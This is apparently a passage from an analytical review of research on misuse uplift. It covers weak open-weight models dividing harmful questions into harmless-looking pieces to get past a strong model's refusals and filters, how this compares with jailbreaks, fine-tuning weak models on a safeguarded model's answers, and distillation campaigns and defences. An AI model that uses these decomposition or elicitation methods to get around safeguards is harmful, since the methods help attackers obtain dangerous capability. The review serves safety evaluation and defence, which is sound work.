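Brown and colleagues define uplift as the added capacity for harm beyond what attackers could achieve with their own knowledge and tools. The formula uses the weak model, W, to represent that knowledge and those tools, so its accuracy depends on how well W matches them. It overstates how much the strong model adds for an attacker who has a better open-weight model than W.

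### Building questions that need both models

Brown and colleagues set three conditions for a useful question. Weak models must get it wrong, strong models with safeguards must refuse it, and strong helpful-only models must be able to answer it. The last condition rules out questions that weak models get wrong only because no model can answer them.

They call their method Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rewrote WMDP questions into more dangerous ones on the same topics. Three filters then applied the three conditions in turn.

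| Stage | Biology questions left | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 writes candidates | 4,800 | |
| Strong helpful-only models all agree on the answer | 4,042 | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet refuses | 1,227 | 30% |
| Weak models are wrong in at least four runs of five | 50 | 4% |

The paper's appendix gives a different starting number. It describes three rounds of 3,000, 2,000 and 2,500 candidates, or 7,500 in total. Of these, 57 survived, and the team then removed the seven most similar, leaving 50. With either starting number, about 1% of the candidates or fewer survived.

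The most informative filter is the last, whose weak models were Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral 8x22B, a larger open-weight model from Mistral AI. A random guesser choosing among four answers is wrong in at least four runs of five about 63% of the time. If the weak models had only guessed on the 1,227 refused questions, several hundred would have survived the filter. Only a few dozen did, so the open-weight models already knew something useful about most of the questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused. Refusal is evidently a poor guide to whether a strong model has anything to add.

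The team also tried to build such questions from difficult mathematics problems and standard jailbreak test requests, but neither source yielded a question that met both the difficulty and refusal conditions.

### Results with a small weak model

In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B divided each of the 50 questions into related ones, sent those to a strong model, and chose an answer after seeing the replies. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. For the last column, the team first trained Qwen on harmless exam questions to divide questions better, and let it send more related questions.

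| Strong model | Asked directly | Decomposition | Decomposition with a better decomposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 45.3 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 41.6 | 46.0 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was bound to do badly when asked directly, because the team kept only questions that it refused. The team didn't use GPT-5 to select the questions, so GPT-5's 1.3% result is better evidence that strong models in general refuse them.

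The gap between 1.3% and 50.6% overstates the uplift because refusals count as wrong answers. A model that refuses everything scores zero, while random guessing among four answers scores 25% on average. Qwen2.5-7B alone did no better than chance, so the uplift was about 25 points from GPT-5 and about 21 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A stricter baseline, of the same type as the control that Jones and colleagues used, has Qwen do every step, including answering its own related questions. Qwen alone scored between 27.6% and 33.2%, depending on how many questions it asked, and GPT-5 added 17 to 23 points to that. Training Qwen to divide questions did not help when it had no strong model to ask, so the gain from the better decomposer came from better questions to the strong model.

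Lucky guesses inflate all these scores. If the attacker knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, the score is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 50.6% then corresponds to k of about 34%, so under this simple assumption, GPT-5's help let a weak model with almost no relevant knowledge answer about a third of the questions without guessing.

Jones and colleagues left open how their attack compared with a good jailbreak. In a comparison across six strong models, each with the same budget of calls, the best of four jailbreaks beat decomposition on four of the models, and decomposition was clearly ahead only on OpenAI's o3. Both o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused over 90% of the direct questions. Models such as o3-mini had looser safeguards, so an attacker had little reason to split up the task. o3-mini reached about 81% under decomposition and about 86% under the best jailbreak.

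The team built a smaller set of 15 computer security questions in the same way. Strong models refused far fewer of them when asked directly, and the uplift was lower.

### Half the harmless questions met a refusal

GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the subquestions and refused the rest, although each was meant to look harmless. The weak model therefore reached the 45.3% misuse rate with answers to roughly half of its subquestions.

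GPT-5 probably declined many of the fragments for two reasons. Its safety training evidently applies to parts of a harmful question as well as to the whole, and the 7-billion-parameter model that divided the questions may often have left the harmful purpose visible. A more skilful decomposer might get more answers. The rise from 45.3% to 50.6% suggests this, although a difference of five points on 50 questions could be chance.

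GPT-5.2 refused less than GPT-5 in a different experiment. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) reports 3,000 answers that GPT-5.2 gave to divided questions the researchers had made neutral in tone. A judge model counted 1.8% as outright refusals and 19.2% as partial ones. The difference may reflect the wording of the questions more than any change in the model, because the two studies used different questions and decomposers. Together they suggest that an attacker can influence the share of pieces a strong model will answer, and that a refusal rate measured with one decomposer is a poor predictor of the rate with another.

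### When the strong model is willing to answer

Language models often do better on ordinary tasks when a problem is split into parts, and asking a strong model many questions uses more computing than asking it one. Either effect could raise the score even if refusals played no role. Brown and colleagues tested this by running the same attack on the original WMDP questions, which strong models answer freely.

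Decomposition did worse than asking directly on questions the strong model answered, but better on questions it refused. With GPT-4.1 as the strong model and Mixtral 8x22B as the weak one, accuracy on the refused questions rose with the number of subquestions, while a direct request got no answer. Dividing the question therefore lets the attacker avoid a refusal, but it is less accurate than a direct answer from the strong model would be. The weak model has to guess which related facts will matter and then reason from them, while a strong model that answers the question itself skips both steps.

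A side experiment compared the pair with a version of the strong model that doesn't refuse. The team made 126 easier questions and used Llama 3.1 8B as the strong model and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters as the weak one. Llama scored 40% when asked directly, and the pair scored 84%. Because Llama is open-weight, the researchers could also remove its refusals, and that version, asked directly, beat every attack they tried. A pair may recover much of what the strong model knows, but a developer's test of a helpful-only version gives the better estimate of the upper limit for this type of task.

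### A better weak model needs less help

Qwen2.5-7B was far from the best open-weight model available when GPT-5 came out. In a later revision, Brown and colleagues repeated the test with four much larger open-weight models, without the extra training for the decomposer. The scores are in percent, and the one for Kimi K2 alone is calculated from its published uplift.

| Open-weight model | Alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 |
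|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34 | 71 | 81 |
| Kimi K2 | 50 | 76 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68 | 78 | 88 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73 | 73 | 85 |

Qwen3-235B scored 73% alone, much better than Qwen2.5-7B did with GPT-5's help, and gained nothing from GPT-5. An attacker able to run the larger model would have had no reason to use the pair that produced the headline result.

The largest uplifts in the table, for Llama and Kimi, are partly artefacts, because both models refused some of the direct questions and so scored lower on their own. An attacker would use copies without refusals, and the strong model would add less to those. The cleanest comparison is for the two Qwen models. GPT-5 added 0 points for Qwen3-235B and 10 for Qwen2.5-72B, while Google's Gemini 2.5 added 12 and 20. Each gain has a published error of 4 to 6 points, so Gemini's help looks real for both models, but GPT-5's help for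 Qwen2.5-72B is doubtful.

Brown and colleagues argue that the method remains useful even if open-weight models catch up. A provider may run a model much faster than an attacker can, or connect it to tools and private data, and either could help someone who already has an equally capable open-weight model. They also suggest that a weak model can be a cheap, imperfect substitute for a novice. If so, the results with Qwen2.5-7B are also informative about novices.

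### How far to trust fifty questions

The first limit is the small number of questions. A score of 50.6% on 50 questions has a standard error of about 7 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 37% to 64%. Running each question several times reduces noise but adds no new questions. The uplift from GPT-5 over random guessing is more than three standard errors and is very probably real. The differences between decomposers, or between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, are too small to mean much.

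The multiple-choice format also helps the attacker. The model that divides the question is given the right answer alongside three wrong ones, so its subquestions can check the options against each other. A person who wants to do something dangerous has no such list and must produce the answer, then carry it out.

The answer key is a more serious worry, because an answer counts as correct when several strong models agree on it, and such models learn from similar text and can share a mistake. The difficulty filter makes this worse, since a weak model that gives the true answer to a wrongly marked question counts as having failed. If 2% of the 1,227 refused questions had a wrong key, nearly all of those roughly 25 questions could pass the filter and make up about half of the final 50. A strong model that shared the mistake would then pass it on to the weak model, and the test would count this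 as successful misuse.

The team offers some evidence that the questions measure real knowledge. They ranked ten models by their scores on the new questions and on several established biology tests. The ranking on the new questions closely matched the ranking by general biology skill, with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 means the same order. The correlation for WMDP was 0.11. This rules out the possibility that the new questions are meaningless. It is weaker evidence that the answer key is correct, because better models also tend to agree more with the strong models that wrote the key.

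Because the questions were chosen so that weak models fail them, the uplift also applies only to the 4% of refused questions that survived the last filter. It would be much lower on all 1,227, where the weak models already did well. The narrow set suits a provider worried about the rare question that an open-weight model cannot answer, but it greatly overstates how much a strong model adds to misuse in general.

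### Measuring what leaks out

A right-or-wrong score also doesn't measure how sure the attacker is. An attacker who goes from a blind guess to near certainty has learned much more than one who goes from leaning towards the wrong answer to leaning towards the right one, but the score may rise by the same amount for both. In 2024, Glukhov and colleagues proposed a finer measure, which they call impermissible information leakage.

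Their attacker is a small model answering a multiple-choice question. Before the attack, it gives the correct answer a probability p₀, read directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each option. After it has questioned the strong model, the probability is p₁. The leakage is

leakage = p₁ × ln(p₁ / p₀)

The logarithm measures how many times more likely the right answer now seems to the attacker, so it treats a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 the same as a rise from 0.001 to 0.009. Both are ninefold, and ln 9 is about 2.20. But after the second rise the attacker still thinks the right answer is almost certainly wrong, and could do nothing with it. Multiplying by p₁ corrects this by giving the second rise less weight.

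| Belief before | Belief after | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 2.20 ≈ 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.009 × 2.20 ≈ 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.41 ≈ 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.4 × 3.69 ≈ 1.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 × (−0.69) ≈ −0.17 |

The last three rows apply the same formula to additional cases. Leakage is negative if the strong model's replies mislead the attacker. The measure also gives great weight to correcting false confidence. An attacker who starts out almost sure of a wrong answer and ends up undecided scores 1.48, four times as much as one who goes from fairly sure to nearly certain of the right answer. An average over many questions can therefore depend heavily on a few where the small model started out confident in a wrong answer.

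Like uplift, leakage compares the attacker with and without the strong model, so it measures marginal risk rather than the offensiveness of any single reply. Glukhov and colleagues also use it to prove that any limit on leakage makes the model less useful to honest users.

The experiment used WMDP questions in biology and chemistry that Llama Guard, a filter model from Meta, flags as unsafe. The same filter screened the inputs and outputs of a larger model. The experiment compared decomposition with an automated jailbreak that tries to get the answer from a single reply. The table gives the average leakage for each attack, and the last column gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the two attacks were equally good.

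| Small model | Subject | Decomposition | Jailbreak | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Biology | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.034 |
| Mistral 7B | Chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.317 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biology | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.0055 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.0004 |

Decomposition leaked more in all four comparisons, and the filter flagged it less often. The two results for Llama are solid. With four comparisons, a low p-value is more likely to appear by chance, so the biology result for Mistral is weaker than its p-value of 0.034 suggests, and the chemistry result could easily be luck. Mistral's average of 0.95 also has a standard error of 0.22, more than twice Llama's, as one would expect if a few questions with very low starting beliefs accounted for much of the average.

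The design favoured decomposition over jailbreaking. The researchers chose questions that the filter blocks and then used the same filter as the defence, so a jailbreak, which has to get the question itself past the filter, was bound to struggle. Glukhov and colleagues suggest a related reason why jailbreaking did worse. A jailbreak must disguise the question and still get a clear answer to it, whereas an attacker using decomposition learns something from every reply. The larger model's own refusals played little part, since strong models answer WMDP questions when nothing blocks them. In a later control, Brown and colleagues found that asking the questions directly works better than splitting them up.

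### Tests with models from 2026

Newer experiments replace multiple-choice questions with tasks that a computer can check. Open-weight models can now plan over many steps, run programs, and decide when to ask for help. In *Divide, Consult, Conquer*, Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) gave four such models access to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The four models came from Google, Meta and Alibaba, had 12 to 31 billion parameters, and had been modified to remove their refusals.

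The experiments used two tests of hacking skill. CyBench consists of puzzles from security competitions in which the solver must recover a hidden string. BountyBench uses real flaws in real software, and an attack counts only if it works on the flawed version and fails after the official repair. A program grades both tests, so no answer key depends on agreement among models.

The tasks are selected by the same logic as the biology questions. A task qualifies if the strong model can solve it but refuses it under a stricter policy, and the weak model fails it three times with all the supporting software but without the strong model. The table shows how many qualifying tasks each weak model solved with the strong model's help in up to three attempts.

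| Weak model | CyBench, GPT-5.5 | CyBench, Opus 4.8 | BountyBench, GPT-5.5 | BountyBench, Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 8 of 14 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 of 16 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 4 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 6 of 21 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2 of 21 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 8 |

Russinovich and colleagues call these shares capability uplift, but they are not misuse uplift as defined above, because the denominator excludes every task that the weak model could already do. Each test has 43 tasks. If Gemma-4-31B still solves every task it solved alone, GPT-5.5 adds 8 tasks on CyBench, or 19 percentage points, and 3 on BountyBench, which raises Gemma's success rate there from 33% to 40%. These gains are real but much smaller than the shares of 57% and 33%.

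As in the 2024 experiments, the score a weak model got on its own did not predict how much it would gain from a strong model's help. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B each solved 14 BountyBench tasks alone, but GPT-5.5 helped Gemma solve three more and did not help Qwen solve any more. The choice of strong model mattered less. On the CyBench tasks that qualified for both strong models, Muse-Glimmer-30B solved the same six with either.

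Some of the tasks recovered after three failures may have been solved by luck, and the biology questions have the same problem. A model that solves a task one time in five fails three attempts about half the time, and would then succeed within three more attempts about half the time without help. Running the weak models again without a strong one would have shown how many tasks were solved by luck. Muse-Glimmer's 0 of 22 and 0 of 13 suggest that retrying alone does not recover much, at least for that model, but Gemma-4-31B may have been able to solve more tasks by retrying.

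The refusals were also partly artificial. Under its developer's ordinary safeguards, GPT-5.5 solved 32 of the 43 CyBench tasks when asked directly. It refused them only after the researchers added an instruction with a stricter policy, which they also attached to every consultation. They consider this setup conservative because the help had to get past the stricter policy too. The experiment does show that splitting up a task can get around a policy that blocks the whole task. But an attacker who wanted these tasks done could have asked GPT-5.5 directly, so the measured uplift applies to a hypothetical product with stricter safeguards.

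Russinovich and colleagues also had Gemma-4-31B respond to requests connected with a hypothetical biological attack. A language model graded the answers out of 100 against criteria written by a human expert. The average was 62.3 for Gemma alone, 75.3 with the supporting software, and 83.1 when Gemma could also consult either of two strong models. The paper's summary attributes the whole rise from 62.3 to 83.1 to consultation, but 13.0 of those 20.8 points came from the software, which also gave Gemma information about the grading criteria. Consulting a strong model added the other 7.8 points. The scores rate only the written plans.

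Another benchmark, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026), tests whether newer strong models still accept pieces of harmful tasks. It includes 253 harmful office and computing tasks, such as falsifying records, given whole or divided to seven models that can operate software, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Six of the seven completed at most 2.8% of the whole tasks but between 42.7% and 68.3% of the divided ones. Most failures on the divided tasks were ordinary mistakes, not refusals.

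The same model carried out every piece in these tests, so they measure how willing a strong model is to do the pieces, not what a strong and a weak model can do together. For the weak model, Kothamasu and colleagues ran a version of Llama 3.1 8B without refusals, which attempted every whole task and completed none. This shows that the tasks are hard for a small model from 2024, but not that they are hard for the open-weight models an attacker could download in 2026. GLM-5.3, one of the six models that refused whole tasks but completed many divided ones, has public weights, and a copy without refusals might have done much of the work with no closed model involved.

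## Training the weak model on the strong model's harmless answers

In the attacks described so far, the attacker needs the strong model for every harmful task. An attacker can also use the strong model only for training, by collecting its answers to harmless questions and fine-tuning a weak model on them. After that, the attacker uses the weak model alone. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, call this an elicitation attack.

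Training a weak model on a strong model's harmless answers is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns from the outputs of a more capable teacher model. Developers commonly use distillation to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models, and the student usually trains on the same kind of work that it will later do. In an elicitation attack, the student trains on answers about a harmless subject, but the attacker wants it to improve at a harmful one that the teacher would refuse to help with. The attack succeeds only if skill carries over from the harmless subject to the harmful one.

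There is some reason to expect that training a weak model on a strong model's harmless answers will help it with harmful tasks. In 2024 experiments by Jones and colleagues, worked examples from a strong model helped Mixtral write harmful scripts, but the examples were part of the prompt, so Mixtral needed new ones for each task. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the model keeps what it learned.

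### The experiment

Kaunismaa and colleagues used four open-weight models with 8 to 72 billion parameters as the weak models. Other people had already modified these versions to remove their refusals. In most of the experiments, the strong model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered about 5,000 harmless questions from a scientific field close to the harmful one. The team fine-tuned each weak model on the questions and answers, then tested it on eight hazardous chemistry tasks that Anthropic's safeguards are meant to block.

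Before training, the team had a language model rate how useful each substance in the questions would be for weapons, and dropped the substances with high ratings. Any gain therefore came from material that a provider would have no reason to refuse. A real attacker would not take this precaution. The team also kept the answers close to a set length, because both grading methods tend to reward longer answers.

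### Performance gap recovered

The main result is a ratio. Let W be the weak model's score on a task before the extra training, F its score afterwards, and S the score of the strong model when a jailbreak has removed its refusals. Then

performance gap recovered = (F − W) / (S − W)

Suppose, with invented scores, that the weak model scores 1 before fine-tuning and 1.78 after, while the strong model scores 3. Training closed 0.78 of the 2-point gap, or 39%. The value is 0% if the weak model's score did not change, 100% if it matched the strong model's, negative if it fell, and above 100% if it exceeded the strong model's. Kaunismaa and colleagues average this percentage over their eight tasks.

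Performance gap recovered is easy to confuse with misuse uplift, the extra share of harmful tasks completed. The ratio compares the quality of answers, so a model that recovers 39% of the gap may still fail every task. The ratio also depends on how wide the gap was. If the weak model scores 1, the strong model 1.2 and the fine-tuned model 1.3, the ratio is 150%, although fine-tuning raised the weak model's score by only 0.3 points, less than half as much as in the first example.

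### What the strong model's answers added

Of the four models, Llama 3.3 70B recovered the most of the gap, 38.8%, and Llama 3.1 8B recovered the least, 24.7%. Kaunismaa and colleagues compared these results with two controls that used roughly the same amount of training text. In one, they trained the weak model on questions and answers it had written itself, to test whether practice alone helps. In the other, they trained it on open chemistry textbooks, from school to undergraduate level, to test whether public material would do as well. Both controls gave small gains or made the models worse, so the practice itself does not explain the result.

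The textbook control is less convincing than the other control. School and undergraduate textbooks are more elementary than the detailed answers the team requested from Claude, and they are a small part of what a determined person could find in print. The model also trained on them as continuous text, but on Claude's output as questions and answers. The control shows that these textbooks are a poor substitute for the strong model, but it doesn't rule out other public sources.

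Neither control replaces the closed model with a better open-weight one. If an unguarded open-weight model could write equally good answers, the attacker would not need Claude. The same issue arose in the biology experiments, where GPT-5 added nothing to Qwen3-235B. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both date from 2024, and an attacker in late 2026 could start from a much better open-weight model. Such a model might gain less from the same answers, or it might make better use of a newer teacher's answers.

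### What changed the size of the effect

The team varied the training data while keeping Llama 3.3 70B as the student.

| Source of the answers | Subject | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Harmless chemistry, main experiment | 38.8% |
| Claude 4 Opus | Harmless chemistry, same substances | 71.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Organic synthesis, harmless | 33.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Biology | 16.9% |
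| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Inorganic chemistry | 11.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Harmful chemistry | 50.9% |

A better teacher made the largest difference. Each newer model in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's series produced a better student, and the student trained on Claude 4 Opus recovered 71.1% of the gap, still measured with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet as S. On the invented scale from above, that student scores 2.42. If Claude 4 Opus itself scored 4, the student would have recovered only 47% of the distance to its own teacher. The experiment therefore shows that Llama came close to a strong model less than a year older than Claude 4 Opus, but gives little evidence of how close it came to Claude 4 Opus.

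This result implies that an open-weight model can become more dangerous after release, even if its developer changes nothing, because later closed models supply better answers to train on. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss for their worst-case test in August 2025, so they could not have used answers from strong models released afterwards.

Kaunismaa and colleagues warn that if a strong model far exceeds some dangerous level of capability, an open-weight model could learn to cross that level too. How far the strong model must exceed it depends on the share of the gap between the two models that the open-weight model recovers. If the dangerous level is 3 on the invented scale, a student that starts at 1 and recovers 39% of the gap reaches it only when its teacher scores about 6.1. The calculation also assumes that the student recovers the same share however far ahead the teacher is.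 The comparison of teachers cannot confirm that, because all its percentages use the same older model as the upper mark.

Performance on some tasks stopped improving after 500 training examples, while on others it was still rising at 10,000. In their slides for the International Conference on Learning Representations, Kaunismaa and colleagues say that about 1,000 examples are enough for a significant gain.

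The subject of the questions also mattered. Organic synthesis, the subject closest to the test tasks, gave 33.7%, while inorganic chemistry gave 11.2%. The paper concludes that the attack works only with similar subjects, but the slides say that other subjects help "somewhat less", which fits the numbers better. Biology, which is well outside the target field, gave 16.9%, half as much as organic synthesis and about four standard errors above zero.

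The drop also implies that imitation of Claude's general style can explain at most about 11 of the 34 points. Claude wrote the answers in every subject, and they had much the same length and layout. If Llama had merely learned to sound like Claude, training on inorganic chemistry answers would have helped as much as training on organic synthesis answers. A style specific to organic chemistry, such as the usual order and vocabulary of a written procedure, is harder to separate from knowledge of the subject.

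Kaunismaa and colleagues find the drop somewhat promising for defenders, since a provider would have to restrict only the neighbouring field. But that field is large, and much of it is everyday work in industry and medicine. A demonstration system that Anthropic had fitted with strict filters refused 99.92% of the team's ordinary chemistry questions, but harmless questions of another kind still yielded training data that recovered 49.0% of the gap, against 47.2% with data from an unguarded model. The same filters also refused 26% of a standard set of chemistry exam questions, which was already a heavy burden on honest users.

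### How much the safeguards achieved

When safeguards work as intended, the attacker gets only harmless answers. To measure how much this limits the attacker, the team also trained Llama on harmful answers, again from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Training on harmful answers recovered 50.9% of the gap, compared with 33.7% for harmless ones, so the safeguards reduced the effect by about a third.

The estimate is rough. The 33.7% figure has a standard error of 3.6 points, so even if the 50.9% were exact, the true reduction could be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly a half. To keep the test fair, the harmful set also left out every substance in the eight test tasks. If those substances had been included, harmful answers would probably have helped more and the safeguards would have looked more valuable.

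Training Llama on harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus improved it more (71.1%) than training it on harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (50.9%). On this evidence, a provider that blocks every harmful answer and then releases a better model may still leave attackers better off than before.

### Skill or facts

A student model could improve because it has learned facts about the harmful subject or because it has become better at the work in general. To test for learned facts, Kaunismaa and colleagues checked how often Llama's answers on four of the eight tasks contained a correct overall method, using 40 answers per task before training and 40 after. The share rose from 0% to 11% on one task, fell from 23% to 0% on another, and hardly changed on the other two.

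The team calls the rise concerning because it suggests that a model can learn a harmful fact from harmless data. But 11% of 40 is four or five answers, and a change of that size could be due to chance. The loss on the other task, from about nine answers to none, is much less likely to be due to chance. Fine-tuning evidently overwrote some of what Llama knew. When the team supplied the correct method in the prompt, the fine-tuned model generally used it at least as well as the original did, which suggests a gain in general skill.

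General skill in chemistry transfers easily from one substance to another, but training on harmless answers should help less where the obstacle is a specific piece of knowledge that those answers would never contain. In their slides, Kaunismaa and colleagues name biology as a field that may depend more on knowledge, and leave open whether the attack works there.

### What the grades measure

All these percentages depend on grading long chemistry answers, which is difficult. The usual method is a keyword rubric, which counts how many of the technical terms that often appear in good answers also appear in a new one. Here the good answers came from a helpful-only version of Claude 3.6 Sonnet. By this method, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 61.5% of the gap.

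The team distrusted that figure and built a second method, called anchored comparison. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compares the answer with several reference answers on each of the task's three or four main stages. The score runs from 0 to 8, where 4 means as good as the references. The 38.8% and every figure in the table above come from this method.

The team tested both methods in three ways.

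| Check | Keyword rubric | Anchored comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that lowered the score | 10.5% | 50.9% |
| Agreement with human experts on the better of two answers | 75% | 88% |
| Score of published, expert-checked procedures | About the same as Llama's answers | Well above Claude's answers |

For the first check, another model inserted realistic mistakes into good answers. The rubric missed nearly all of them, because an answer can contain the right terms and still be wrong. The comparison method did much better but missed half.

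For the second, specialists judged 120 pairs of answers to four of the tasks. A rule that always prefers the longer answer would have agreed with them 72% of the time. The rubric agreed 75% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance, so on this test it was hardly better than measuring length. Anchored comparison agreed 88% of the time, which is a real improvement, although agreeing about which of two answers is better is easier than recognising whether either would work.

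The third check used harmless tasks with known answers, taken from a journal of tested chemical procedures. The published procedures contained about 40% of the rubric's keywords, while Claude's answers contained 82%. Answers apparently score higher on the rubric when they resemble those of the models that supplied the keywords. A student trained to write like Claude would score higher for the same reason, which is a good reason to discount the 61.5%.

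Under anchored comparison, the published procedures scored 4.6, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.6 and Llama 0.8. These scores come from harmless tasks, so they are only a rough guide to hazardous ones. If the hazardous tasks had produced similar scores, a Llama that recovered 38.8% of the gap between the two models would score about 1.5. Both that score and Claude's 2.6 are well below the 4.6 for tested procedures.

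A score also does not convert into a chance of success, because a mistake in one critical step can ruin a whole procedure. If a procedure has ten such steps, a model that gets each right 50% of the time succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, and one that gets each right 70% of the time succeeds in about 3% of attempts. Going from 80% to 90% raises the success rate from 11% to 35%. The same improvement in the text can therefore matter very little or a great deal, depending on how accurate the model was at the start, and a grader that misses half the planted errors cannot measure that. The experiment showed that the fine-tuned models wrote better answers, but it did not test whether anyone could carry them out.

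### Compared with dividing a task at the time of use

The two attacks leave different evidence with the provider. An attacker who divides a task between models at the time of use sends questions related to that task and sends more for every new task, so the provider has repeated chances to notice. In an elicitation attack, the attacker sends the questions once, before any harmful work begins. They concern a whole field rather than a particular goal, and one set of answers served for all eight tasks in the experiment. After that, the provider receives nothing more, and closing the account does not stop the attack.

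The fine-tuned model also remains after the attack. Like copies of open models with their refusals removed, it can circulate outside either developer's control.

Fine-tuning gives the attacker less precise help than dividing a task between the two models. In a divided task, the strong model answers questions chosen for the problem at hand, and a better strong model improves the results as soon as it is available. A fine-tuned weak model can use only what it learned in training, and it benefits from a newer strong model only if someone trains it again. Training a large model also takes more skill and computing power than sending questions to one.

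Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that providers could restrict scientific help to customers whose identity they have checked, and that developers of open-weight models could test before release how much their models gain from a strong model's answers, though they describe neither measure as perfect.

### Distillation on an industrial scale

Companies have come to treat distillation as a security problem mainly because of competitors. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude and improve their own models. It described huge volume, repetitive requests and a narrow focus as the signs of such a campaign.

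The three companies wanted general abilities such as reasoning and programming, and Anthropic did not accuse them of seeking help with weapons. But *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that a copy may have the original's capabilities without its safety measures. If the copier also publishes the weights, attackers can replace the weak model in every attack described so far with this stronger one.

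An elicitation attack takes far fewer requests. Kaunismaa and colleagues used 5,000 questions, while the smallest of the three campaigns involved over 150,000 exchanges, about 30 times as many. Small sets can be useful in ordinary research as well. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, which summarises a Reuters investigation, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into training data for Qwen2.5-72B. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) proposes rating attackers by how many requests they can make and how many different questions they have. An elicitation attack needs very few of either, so limits designed to stop millions of requests would not affect it.

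OpenAI has studied a similar transfer in hacking. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, says that a model trained on many harmless answers about programming and defensive security may learn skills that also help attackers. The company trained two copies of the same student model on a teacher model's work. One saw the teacher's exact reasoning, the intermediate steps a model writes before it answers, and the other saw only what users see, including summaries of that reasoning. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the student that saw the exact reasoning usually did better after fine-tuning. After further training, it was ahead only when both students had the largest computing budget tested.

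That comparison measures how much the hidden reasoning adds beyond the ordinary answers. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that harmless answers alone were enough to improve a weak model, so protecting the reasoning would do little to stop their attack.

Yet the strongest recent defences protect the strong model's reasoning. OpenAI reports that attempts to extract it from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says that its new methods cut the data distillers harvest by about 90 to 99%. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, that figure counts extracted reasoning, and fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests trigger the safeguard by mistake. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*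 notes that Anthropic's figures have not been independently audited and cover only its own platform.

Ordinary answers are much harder to protect, because customers pay for them. *DistillGuard* (2026) compared defences that alter or restrict a model's outputs and found them generally insufficient. It also notes that a distillation request looks like any other request to the provider. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that buyers have obtained logs of conversations held through legitimate accounts, so the person who trains the weak model may never have sent the provider a question.

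Another approach makes the outputs less useful for training. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, had a language model rewrite a teacher's reasoning so that the final answers stayed correct but students learned less from it. One version also leaves a watermark, a statistical signature that shows up in any student trained on the text. In tests, they detected it reliably with almost no false alarms. A watermark could help a company prove that a competitor had copied its model, but it would do little against someone who trains a weak model in private, because the company would need access to the student to test it.

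## Recorded misuse and trials with people

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the tasks and programmed the attackers. Evidence about real attackers comes mostly from threat reports, in which AI companies and security teams describe operations they have found. The AI companies write about their own customers, usually after closing those customers' accounts.

Many of these operations divide the work or use more than one model, but few use one model to do the parts that another refuses. Sending innocent-looking pieces of a task to a single model is simpler than this kind of pairing, as is using one model for text and another for pictures.

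### Divided requests to a single model

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, its label for groups that abuse AI). Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group, which the company suspects of working for a state, had Claude carry out much of the campaign with little supervision. The attackers broke the work into small tasks that looked innocent out of context. The report covers only Claude, so it is evidence that attackers split up tasks to misuse one model, not that they combined it with an unguarded one.

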